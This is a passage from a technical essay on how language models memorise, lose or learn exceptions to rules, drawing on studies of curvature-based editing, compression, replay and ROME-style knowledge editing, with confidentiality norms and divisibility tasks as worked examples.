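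Bernstein and colleagues trained another classifier with wrong labels on a tenth of its photographs. These mislabelled photographs are closer to exceptions to a norm, because a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" looks like any other photograph of a cat, just as a secret that ought to be revealed may look like many that ought to be kept. The first layer still treated correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs differently. In a layer near the end, the two groups separated well when the researchers calculated curvature from correctly labelled photographs alone, but much less well when they included the mislabelled ones. When they edited all the layers together, only the calculation from correctly labelled photographs separated the true task from the errors.

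Whether a direction counts as shared therefore depends on the sample of data. If a developer estimates curvature from text that rarely involves life-threatening danger, the directions that handle such danger will look flat and the edit may remove them. In the toy calculation above, a direction with curvature 100 for one passage in 1,000 had an average of 0.1. If 100 of the 1,000 passages depended on it, the average would be 10, well above that of the grammar direction. Adding passages about life-threatening danger to the sample might therefore protect a reasoned exception, though neither study tried it. It would do little for arbitrary exceptions, since each may have its own direction.

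Bernstein and colleagues also tested small transformers that had to infer a hidden formula from examples in the prompt. During training, the transformers first became good at unfamiliar formulas, then got worse as they memorised the formulas in the training set. Removing flat directions from the middle layer's MLP recovered about half of the lost ability, but the same edit anywhere else in the network only hurt performance.

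Their main method removes memorised cases in bulk and cannot target a single one. They also tried a variant that calculates curvature from one image and removes the sharpest directions for that image. This was fairly precise for mislabelled photographs. The target often returned to its true label, while the classifier still reproduced 99.8 per cent of the wrong labels after losing nine directions. The variant was less precise for noise images, where removing nine directions for one image cut accuracy on the whole noise set from 100 to 75.6 per cent. How selectively a memorised case can be removed seems to depend on how much it has in common with the others.

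Evidence from training also suggests that rare cases have their own directions. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how updates from different training texts affect memorised passages in the Pythia models, a family with public training records. The models had memorised some passages that occurred five times or fewer. Updates from other text were, on average, at right angles to the directions that mattered for these passages, so they disturbed the passages little. Passages that occurred more often tended to lie where other text overwrote them, and needed repetition to stay memorised. The researchers studied only 32 passages of each kind per model. They found the lower layers most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited later layers of a different model, so the two studies do not identify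 a single place where memorised text is stored.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Removing memorised cases would be harmless if a model never needed them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it often does. Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised a training example by comparing two probabilities:

P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it).

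This is close to 0 for a regular verb, because a learner that has never seen "walk" can still produce "walked". It is close to 1 for "go".

The argument starts from the long tail in real data. A few kinds of case are very common, and a great many are so rare that a training set contains one example of each or none. Suppose a collection of bird photographs has a single picture of a rare species. Memorising the picture will help if the species turns up again from time to time, but is useless if nothing like it ever appears again. A learner cannot distinguish these two cases from one example, so it has to memorise both kinds to perform as well as possible.

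Feldman also calculates the cost of not doing so. Each example that appears once and that the learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error on new cases, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a kind of case, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The formula gives τ, the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. τ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples appear once. Fitting none of them raises a learner's error rate by about 7 percentage points, when the lowest achievable rate is about 15 per cent.

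The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. Memorising a wrong label is worthwhile if it is the only evidence about its kind of case, but can do harm if many similar examples show the right answer. A learner may therefore discard an exception to a norm as noise. If it groups all shared secrets together, for example, a disclosure made to save a life conflicts with thousands of other cases. But if it already treats danger to life as a separate kind of case, it has good reason to memorise even one example. Feldman's theory takes the division into kinds as given, so it cannot predict which will happen.

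Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman reports later work with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing one memorised picture from the training set sharply lowered accuracy on a similar unusual picture in the test set but had little effect on the other test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of their features. However, the theory concerns classifiers, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical data.

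### Are rare facts always lost first?

Feldman's theory implies that anything that limits memorisation, including compression, will reduce accuracy most for rare groups. Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, by pruning weights or storing them less precisely. If rare cases are generally fragile, compression could remove an exception that nobody had tried to edit.

The best evidence for this comes from *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026). They damaged eight language models in seven ways, including random noise and three standard compression methods, and tested only facts that the undamaged model knew. The more often a country and its capital occurred together in a large public collection of text, the more damage it took before the model stopped naming that capital. The median correlation was 0.42,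 and it was positive in all eight models. The correlation was similar for science questions (0.38). When the model only had to look up a code in the prompt, the code's frequency hardly mattered (0.08).

The mistakes resembled over-regularisation. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one that is more common in text than the right one. What survived depended less on rarity than on how clearly the undamaged model had preferred the right answers on a task and how much the model had to write. The results hold only for short answers.

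Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. Across 11 compression methods, mild compression affected well-known and obscure facts about equally. Under stronger compression, accuracy on well-known facts often fell by a larger proportion, though it remained the highest. Wang and Bagci attribute the difference to how the facts were grouped. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the thing asked about, while in Wang and Bagci's data the rarity of the answer mattered. Wu and colleagues also included questions the original model could not answer reliably. A model that gets an obscure question right by guessing a common answer may well keep guessing it after compression, which would make obscure knowledge seem less affected by compression than it is.

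Ordinary compression does not reproduce the order that Merullo and colleagues found, in which recitation suffers most and reasoning least. In *UniComp* (2026), one pruned model kept 84 per cent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. Part of that gap may come from the format, because the knowledge tests were multiple choice, and Wang and Bagci found that choosing an answer survives damage better than producing one. Pruning also selects weights by criteria other than the average curvature used in Merullo and colleagues' edit, so we should not expect the same order from every way of shrinking a model.

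Model size probably matters too. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The paper's mathematical model explains this by competition for space. A network with room for N features keeps the N most useful, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by the share of the task it accounts for. In a larger network, common tasks leave room to spare and stop overwriting what the network has learned about rare ones. A large model may therefore hold more exceptions, although this does not show that they would survive an edit.

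### Rare exceptions to a norm

If compression affects norms the way it affects facts, it could remove some of a norm's exceptions while preserving the norm itself. Court orders to reveal secrets appear in text much less often than ordinary secrets, so a compressed model might still keep confidences but no longer recognise that a court can require disclosure.

Limited evidence suggests that broad conduct occupies sharply curved directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines the directions linked to a model's overall character and finds none that are flat. Their total curvature was almost seven times that of comparable random directions. The paper measured the curvature of a loss based on behaviour, so its figures do not carry over directly to the average loss on text, and it did not examine exceptions.

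Exceptions to the same norm may also differ in how easily they are lost. The principle behind the danger exception also applies to medical advice, emergencies and many other subjects. A model that has learned it as one principle may use the same directions for all of them, which would raise the average curvature of those directions. The principle behind the lawyer's exception for unpaid fees applies to far fewer subjects. On this reasoning, that exception would be among the first lost, even if a model had learned it as a rule and could apply it to new cases.

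## What happens to a rule when a model is taught a new exception?

Developers sometimes need to add an exception to a rule that a model follows. Suppose a new law requires people to report a certain kind of fraud even if they learn of it in confidence. A developer would want the model to report such fraud and still guard other secrets as carefully as before. In experiments with numbers, language models that learned an exception often began to get similar cases wrong, even though the rule still applied to those cases and the training repeated correct examples of them. All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as those using numbers or invented grammars, and none of it tests norms.

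### Evidence that fits two rules

If a model is trained only on examples of people keeping secrets unrelated to fraud, those examples fit the rules "keep all secrets" and "keep all secrets except those about fraud" equally well. A model that learns the broader rule has generalized reasonably, though later evidence may show that the rule is wrong.

Language models seem to fall back on the more common pattern when they have little other information. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can infer a language's grammar from examples. When the models could not draw on prior knowledge of the language, their answers tended to follow the pattern found in most languages.

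An exception is also hard to detect if the rule is only usually right. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm call warns of eagles. Suppose an eagle is present for 80 per cent of all alarms, but for only 10 per cent of those given by a monkey named Brutus. One false alarm from Brutus is weak evidence that he is an exception, because a fifth of all alarms are false. The other monkeys need to hear several false alarms from him before they have good reason to treat him as one.

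AI researchers met a related problem in the 1970s, when they tried to express everyday knowledge in formal logic. In *On Reasoning by Default*, the computer scientist Reiter discusses the statement that birds fly. If it means that all birds fly, it contradicts the fact that penguins are birds that do not fly. Writing the exceptions into the rule removes the contradiction, but then a program has to prove that a bird called Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception before it can conclude that Tweety flies. It cannot prove this if it knows only that Tweety is a bird.

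Reiter's solution was to let the program assume that a bird flies unless it can deduce that the bird is an exception. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed this idea into a formal system, with rules such as

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x).

By default, we may conclude that a bird flies if nothing we know rules it out. This kind of reasoning is called non-monotonic because a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that we should withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. We should still believe that Tweety is a bird and that robins fly.

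To withdraw only the right conclusions, a program needs a record of what each one was based on. Reiter describes a travel-planning program that assumes a customer will set out from Palo Alto and is then told that the trip starts in Los Angeles. It has to replan the first leg of the trip, and perhaps the last, but can leave the rest alone. Reiter proposes storing each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, so that the program can delete any that relied on a false assumption. A language model keeps no record of which answers depend on which assumptions.

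### One component shared by many cases

In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) suggest that models have trouble changing a rule for some cases and not others because a model that treats many cases alike often reuses one internal component for all of them. They call this component a lifted state. This reuse lets the model apply a rule to new cases, but it also means that a change meant for one case can affect the others.

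They describe each component by a filter and a value. The filter determines how strongly a case activates the component, and the value is the vector that the component then contributes. If q(e) is the vector that represents a case e, the activation of component k is

aₖ(e) = σ(zₖ · q(e)),

where zₖ is the filter. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is a function that rises with this total. The model's internal vector for the case is then

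h(e) = Σ aₖ(e)φₖ + r(e),

where φₖ is the value of component k and r(e) is everything specific to the case. A single neuron in an MLP works much like this, but Park and Choi allow a component to be spread over many neurons or layers.

A rule can spread to cases the model has not seen. Suppose a model represents numbers by two features, whether they are even and whether they are multiples of 4, so 22 is (1, 0) and 24 is (1, 1). Training the model to label 22 "positive" raises the weight of evenness in the component's filter. Because 24 is also even, it now activates the component more strongly, and the model is likely to label it "positive" too.

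Now suppose the model has to learn that 24 is "negative". Write v for a component's contribution to a case, its activation multiplied by its value, and Δv for the change in that contribution during training. If the activations for two cases e and e′ differ by at most ε₁ before the change and ε₂ after it, then

‖Δv(e) − Δv(e′)‖ ≤ ε₂‖φ₂‖ + ε₁‖φ₁‖,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the component's old and new values and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For example, let the activation be 0.90 for 22 and 0.88 for 24, and let the value be +1, which supports "positive". If training changes the value to −1, the component's contribution falls by 1.80 for 22 and by 1.76 for 24. The two changes differ by only 0.04, the most the bound allows. The component now supports "negative" for both numbers.

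The model can avoid this in several ways. It can change how it represents 24 so that the number no longer activates the component, a change Park and Choi call rerouting. It can also narrow the filter, for example by giving the feature "multiple of 4" a large negative weight. This leaves 22 unaffected, but works only if the model already represents what distinguishes 24 from 22. Or it can leave the component unchanged and add another that overrides it for multiples of 4, much as the shared-rule account of storage proposes.

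The bound follows from simple algebra and holds for any system with this form, so it is not evidence that language models contain such components. It also applies only to one component's contribution, and other components can still change the final answer. Experiments are needed to test whether models share components in this way and whether they avoid the bound.

### Teaching that multiples of 4 are different

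Park and Choi tested the idea by teaching models to label whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as "positive" or "negative". In the first stage, even numbers and multiples of 5 were positive, and multiples of 3 were negative. They left out all multiples of 4, so the examples fitted both "even numbers are positive" and the narrower rule "even numbers that aren't multiples of 4 are positive". In the second stage, they taught the models that multiples of 4 are negative, while repeating examples from the other groups with their old labels.

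The groups did not overlap. Here "ordinary even numbers" means even numbers that are not multiples of 3, 4 or 5, such as 14 and 22. The multiples of 3 and 5 were all odd.

| Group | Label | Examples in stage one | Examples in stage two | Test numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary even numbers | Positive | 8 | 8 | 53 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | Negative | 16 | 8 | 54 |
| Multiples of 4 | Negative, from stage two | 0 | 8 | 80 |
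| Odd multiples of 5 | Positive | 8 | 8 | 27 |

Each stage therefore had 32 examples, half of them positive, and the test numbers did not appear in training. Park and Choi used seven models with 4 to 32 billion weights: three from Google's Gemma 3 family, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model five times, using a different sample of examples each time. They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

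After the first stage, the models generally labelled multiples of 4 positive, so they had learned the broader rule. In the second stage, most of them quickly improved on multiples of 4, but their accuracy on ordinary even numbers fell and then only partly recovered. Both training methods produced this pattern. Accuracy on odd multiples of 3 mostly held up.

If the models had stored the multiples of 4 as separate entries, as Mooney and Califf's program stored "arose", learning them should not have affected 22. But those entries also would not have helped the models with unseen multiples of 4. This exception is a narrower rule, so it is more like the exception to keeping confidences when someone is in danger than like the irregular past tense "went".

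### The multiples of 5

Performance on ordinary even numbers may have dropped simply because the new examples made the models output "negative" more often. The odd multiples of 5 served as a control for this. They have the same label as ordinary even numbers but don't belong to the group the exception was taken from, so a general preference for "negative" should reduce performance on both groups equally.

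Accuracy on the multiples of 5 usually fell, but by less than accuracy on ordinary even numbers. With full fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B improved on the multiples of 5 while it learned the exception. The damage was concentrated in the group that the exception belonged to, as the hypothesis predicts. When Park and Choi included multiples of 5 that also belonged to other groups, such as 20, accuracy on these multiples generally fell further.

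The control is weaker than it looks, because the odd multiples of 5 are unusually easy to recognise by their final 5. The only other odd numbers in the test are multiples of 3 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a model can label every odd number correctly from its last digit without checking whether it is divisible by 3. To tell 22 from 24, however, the model has to combine the last two digits, because an even number ending in 2 or 6 is a multiple of 4 only if its tens digit is odd, and one ending in 4 or 8 only if its tens digit is even.

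Accuracy on the ordinary even numbers may have fallen, then, because eight examples on each side were too few to teach a difficult boundary. Park and Choi plotted the accuracy for each group but gave figures only for the average of the four groups, and those averages support this explanation. The table also includes models that learned all four groups together from the start.

| Model | Full fine-tuning, two stages | Full fine-tuning, all together | LoRA, two stages | LoRA, all together |
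|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7 | 80.8 | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.4 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.0 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.7 | 72.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 |

A model that labels every odd number correctly but cannot tell multiples of 4 from other even numbers will average 75 per cent over the four groups. If it calls a share p of all even numbers negative, it scores p on the multiples of 4 and 1 − p on the others, so p cancels out of the average, (1 + 1 + p + 1 − p)/4. Many of the scores are near or below 75 per cent, but those models may still have learned something about the boundary, because mistakes on odd numbers could also have lowered their averages. Gemma 3 27B clearly learned much of the boundary with LoRA. Its average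 of 90.4 per cent requires about 81 per cent accuracy on the two even groups, even if it labelled every odd number correctly.

In 13 of the 14 comparisons, models that learned the rule before the exception finished with higher accuracy than models that learned both together. Park and Choi suggest that the broad rule may serve as a scaffold. Their paper is inconsistent about whether both kinds of training included the same number of updates with the multiples of 4, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But with LoRA, learning both together worked better at all five checkpoints tested for each of OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Larger models did not consistently do better.

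The scores show that correct answers about 22 can become wrong when a model learns about 24. They don't show whether the boundary is difficult because of a shared component or because the models had too few examples. A defender of the hypothesis could argue for the shared component, because the models may already group even numbers together from their original training.

### The same damage without changing any weights

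Park and Choi also taught the exception through in-context learning, in which the examples appear in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. They began with eight examples, including two ordinary even numbers labelled positive, and then added up to eight multiples of 4 labelled negative. As they added more, the models did better on multiples of 4 and worse on ordinary even numbers. Accuracy on multiples of 5 also fell, but by less.

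No weights changed, so overwriting cannot explain this result. But with all the examples added, the prompt contained eight negative even numbers and only two positive ones, so "most even numbers are negative" was a fair summary of the evidence. Accuracy was higher on average, and fell less sharply with each added example, when examples of the original rule came before examples of the exception than when the two were shuffled together.

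Replacing overlapping multiples of 5 with odd ones reduced the damage to both positive groups but made the models worse at multiples of 3. Park and Choi suggest that the models may have started to group numbers as odd or even. Odd multiples of 3 and odd multiples of 5 have different labels, so grouping them together would cause mistakes. The models' answers can therefore show that two groups are linked without showing what links them.

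### Looking for the shared component

Park and Choi compared MLP activations for the four groups during full fine-tuning of five models to see whether the models represented ordinary even numbers and multiples of 4 similarly. In the first stage, the activations for these two even groups generally moved apart, but by less than those for other pairs of groups. The two even groups therefore became closer relative to the other pairs in four of the models, while in the fifth, Llama, they were already relatively close and stayed so. When training introduced the exception, this relative closeness fell immediately in all five models.

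A shared component that the models later split would produce this pattern. But similarities among even numbers may have nothing to do with how a model chooses the label, and the layers involved differed between models. Park and Choi acknowledge that stronger evidence would require intervening on a proposed component. Suppressing it should change the answers for the whole group without changing those for other groups, but they did not report such a test.

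We know of no independent replication. *Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, a conference abstract, appears to describe an earlier version of the same work. It reports that models are prone to fail when data contain nested rules and exceptions, and that they often adopt a general rule too early.

Research on other tasks supports the broader idea that similar cases interfere with one another. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* describes networks that learn two tasks in succession. If the tasks are similar, a network tends to adapt its existing representations, so it learns the second task faster but gets worse at the first. If the tasks differ, it tends to form new representations, which takes longer but harms the first task less. This suggests that a new exception would be most likely to harm the cases that resemble it most.

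Damage may also depend on which rules build on others. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies an artificial grammar with four levels, where the rules at each level expand symbols into smaller ones. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level and trained the model further, it kept the rules below that level and could still use them to predict text. But when they replaced the rules at the bottom level, the model's predictions were little better than guesses after the initial adjustment, because the higher levels affect the text only through the bottom one. This experiment replaced whole sets of rules rather than adding exceptions, but it suggests that an editor should check whatever depends on the changed rule.

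### Replaying old examples

Repeating old examples during new training is called replay. The idea has roots in brain research. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the hippocampus stores new memories first and helps to reinstate them later. In the paper's simulations, a network could learn new information without losing what it knew if the new examples were mixed with old ones. The 1986 past-tense network, which McClelland helped build, faced the same risk of new learning interfering with old.

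Mixing old and new examples helps because otherwise each update fits only the newest ones. In an experiment in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on categories one at a time became much worse at the first while it learned the second. It performed better when the categories alternated.

The two-feature example from earlier shows what replay can do for an exception. Suppose the filter starts with a weight of 3 on "even" and 0 on "multiple of 4", and the model answers "positive" if a number's score is above zero. Each lesson that 24 is negative lowers both weights by 2, and each replay of 22 raises the weight on "even" by 2.

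| Step | Weight on "even" | Weight on "multiple of 4" | Score for 22 | Score for 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Teach 24 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Replay 22 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Teach 24 | 1 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Replay 22 | 3 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

The score for 22 falls with each lesson and recovers with each replay, while the weight on "multiple of 4" keeps falling. By the end, the model labels both 22 and 24 correctly. Without the replays, two lessons would have lowered the score for 22 to −1, and the model would have mislabeled it. If the model had no feature for multiples of 4, it would give 22 and 24 the same score at every step, and no amount of replay could make it label them differently.

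Replaying old training text can work very well when the new material does not contradict it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions to mathematics problems. When this model was then trained to follow general instructions, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 13.1 points more than that of a model that had seen each of its solutions once. Making old training text 6.25 per cent of each batch reduced the difference to 1.1 points.

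In Park and Choi's second stage, old examples made up three quarters of the training, and ordinary even numbers alone made up a quarter, yet accuracy on those numbers still fell. One likely reason is that the replayed examples had to teach the model to distinguish two similar groups, whereas learning to follow instructions gives a model no reason to change its answers in mathematics. The models could also have memorised the eight replayed numbers individually without restoring the rule for the 53 in the test. Park and Choi did not try the second stage without replay, so we cannot tell how much replay contributed to the recovery.

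The models may have kept the old rule even though their accuracy fell. *InstructReplay* (2026) summarises earlier findings that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds, not a loss of ability. Doshi and colleagues' small networks similarly retained some wrong answers they no longer gave. If the old rule survives in the weights, further training might restore it quickly, but users would get wrong answers in the meantime.

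A developer may not have the original training text to replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model generates the replay text itself, without a prompt, and training then discourages it from changing its predictions on that text. This method is weak at protecting a norm's rare exceptions. For example, a model seldom writes about court orders to reveal secrets unless asked, so the generated text might contain few cases of that exception.

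### Adding the exception separately

A developer can add a new component for an exception instead of relying on training to separate the exception from its rule. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tests this approach in a system where several parties share a public rule but have their own private exceptions. Each exception is a separate change to the weights, with a gate that limits where the change applies, so that the party it belongs to can withdraw it later.

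In one test, language models only converted written reports into data, and a program then searched for an exception of a fixed form that fitted the data. The program found the exception the experimenters had planted, and the resulting edit changed none of the other parties' 248,832 decisions. A developer can therefore add an exception without damaging the shared rule, at least when the system has clearly defined inputs and the developer knows what form the exception takes.

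The approach worked much less well when language models wrote the weight changes themselves. Two models independently left out the same condition, which led to 1,575 wrong decisions among the party's possible cases. Both edits matched every record the models had been given, so checking them against those records could not have revealed the mistake. The fraud exception could go wrong in the same way. If every example of reportable fraud involved a bank, an edit could match all the examples and still be wrong about whether the duty covers fraud by a charity.

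## What happens to the exceptions when a rule is edited?

A developer who wants a model to guard secrets more strictly has to change the norm, not just add an exception. One way to do this is knowledge editing, which calculates a small change to the model's weights from a single example. Researchers developed knowledge editing methods for facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and later tried them on grammar and on formulas from mathematics and physics. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies several of these methods to moral judgements. The mathematics of these edits shows when changing a rule will also change its exceptions, but most experiments have not tested this.

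### Changing what a key retrieves

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats part of an MLP as a memory. The first of the MLP's two weight matrices produces the neuron activations, and the second, W, turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the model's running total. We can think of the activations as a key, k, and the output, Wk, as the value that this key retrieves. At the end of the name "Pierre Curie", the key identifies the physicist and the value carries information about him.

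In one example, Meng and colleagues made GPT-2 XL treat Curie's field as medicine. To do this, ROME first averages the activations at the last word of the name over several texts, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "medicine", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a". Finally, it changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*, while disturbing the existing memories as little as possible. If K contains the existing keys and V their values, the new matrix Ŵ has to minimise

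‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Λ is the difference between the new value and the current one, scaled so that k\* retrieves exactly v\*. The matrix C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly the keys from existing text lie along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia.

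The edit changes the output for any other key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If C is the identity matrix, this factor is the overlap between k\* and k, so the outputs for similar cases change together, much as Park and Choi's bound describes. Otherwise, C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common in existing text.

### A rule and an exception with overlapping keys

An example with two weights shows what this means for exceptions. A positive output means that the model keeps a secret, and a negative output means that it discloses it. An ordinary secret has the key (1, 0) and an output of +1. A secret about a danger to life has the key (0.8, 0.6) and an output of −1. The weights (1, −3) produce both outputs, since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 1 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1.

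Suppose a developer strengthens the norm by raising the output for ordinary secrets to +3. A plain update, with C equal to the identity, adds 2 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The weights become (3, −3), and the output for the dangerous secret becomes 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = +0.6. The model now keeps that secret too, although the developer's example did not involve danger.

The result changes if the exception is common in the text used to estimate C. Write e for the exception's key and let C = I + Leeᵀ, where I is the identity and L measures how often the key appears. The factor for the exception is then 0.8/(1 + L), and the factor for the rule is (1 + 0.36L)/(1 + L). Dividing one by the other, as the formula for Λ requires, shows that the exception moves by

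2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.36L).

| L | Change in the exception's output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | +0.60, lost |
| 1 | 1.18 | +0.18, lost |
| 2 | 0.93 | −0.07, barely kept |
| 9 | 0.38 | −0.62, kept |

At L = 9 the new weights are about (3, −5.04). The update makes the second weight more negative, which offsets most of the stronger rule's effect on the exception.

Therefore, only frequent exceptions are protected. If an exception's key appears about once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 will probably not contain it. A rare exception might still be safe if more common text produces nearly the same key.

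The same mechanism also protects regular cases, which is a problem when the goal is to change a rule. Suppose secrets about health have the key (0.8, −0.6), with an output of 2.6. If these secrets are common (L = 9) and the dangerous ones are rare, the update raises the output for health secrets by only 0.38, although the developer wanted a stricter norm for all ordinary secrets. It also moves the output for the exception further in the wrong direction, to +1.82. Leaving all other outputs unchanged makes sense when editing a fact about Pierre Curie, but editing a rule should change some other cases and not others, and C contains no information about which ones should change.

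Deleting the rule, by contrast, strengthens the exception. If the developer uses a plain update to set the output for ordinary secrets to 0, the weights become (0, −3) and the exception's output falls to −1.8, because the exception had been offsetting a rule that is no longer there. The deletion can also reverse the model's decision in other cases. The output for a secret with only a hint of danger, whose key is (0.98, 0.2), goes from +0.38 to −0.6, so the model now discloses it.

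These figures are only an illustration, because real keys contain thousands of numbers and other layers can add to or cancel the effect of an edit. But they show that an exception can be lost, kept or strengthened, depending on the direction of the edit and what else is in C.

### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores, which Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalisation measures whether it still gives that answer when the question is rephrased. Locality, or specificity, measures whether answers outside the intended scope of the edit stay the same.

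Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure all three. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one. They tested locality on neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. For instance, after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to another city, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited fact, and how often it did the reverse for the neighbours.

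| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limits on each weight | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME did well on all three scores, while ordinary fine-tuning changed many of the neighbours. An older test, zsRE, did not detect this damage. It checks locality with one randomly chosen fact, and every method scored between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent, compared with 24.2 for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues point out that random facts are a poor test because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

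Neither test includes exceptions to an edited rule. The Louvre and the Eiffel Tower are both in Paris, so they are two cases of the same regularity. If someone edited a model to form the past tense with -en instead of -ed, a test for exceptions would check that the past tense of "go" is still "went". Locality tests of this kind might check only that Paris is still in France.

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen et al., 2024) comes closer to testing exceptions with what it calls hard negatives. After a model is trained on sentences such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", it is given paragraphs about the same countries that call for a city other than the capital. A model that has learned to name the capital whenever the country comes up will fail. Like a test of exceptions, this checks whether the edit is overused in similar situations. However, the other city is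 not an exception, because the paragraph does not ask for a capital.

Hewitt and colleagues also limit how much an edit may raise a model's average loss on general text. Under their strictest limit, a factor of 1.00001, fine-tuning GPT-J improved the success rate by only 1 per cent. Even this limit might not protect a rare exception. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.5 per token, so the limit allows a rise of 0.000025. If an exception affects one token in a million, the loss on that token could rise by 10 and add only 0.00001 to the average. The probability of the correct token would then fall by a factor of about 22,000, so the edit would erase the exception and still be within the limit.

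### Ripple effects

When a fact changes, a model's answers to some related questions should change too. If a model is edited to say that Lionel Messi has joined a team in Miami, it should also give a different answer about which league he plays in, and perhaps about which country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects and introduce a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them.

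The benchmark has six kinds of question. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should conclude that Prince is the brother's sibling, answer questions about the profession of Prince's siblings, and know who the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label are. It should also recognize the new brother when a question uses Prince's full name. The last two kinds test whether other facts stay unchanged, such as that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister and who his mother is.

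Cohen and colleagues averaged the results for ROME on GPT-2 over three sets of edits, counting only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The model drew the right logical conclusions 26.5 per cent of the time. It gave the right answer only 37.6 per cent of the time when asked about other properties of the same subject, which should not have changed.

ROME therefore appears precise in CounterFact but imprecise in RippleEdits. The scores are not directly comparable, because RippleEdits requires the model to write the right answer, whereas CounterFact only requires it to assign the old answer a higher probability than the new one. CounterFact also checks the same relation for other subjects, such as the city of the Louvre, while RippleEdits checks other relations for the same subject, such as the mother of Prince. ROME uses a key that identifies the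 subject, so other questions about that subject retrieve the altered value too.

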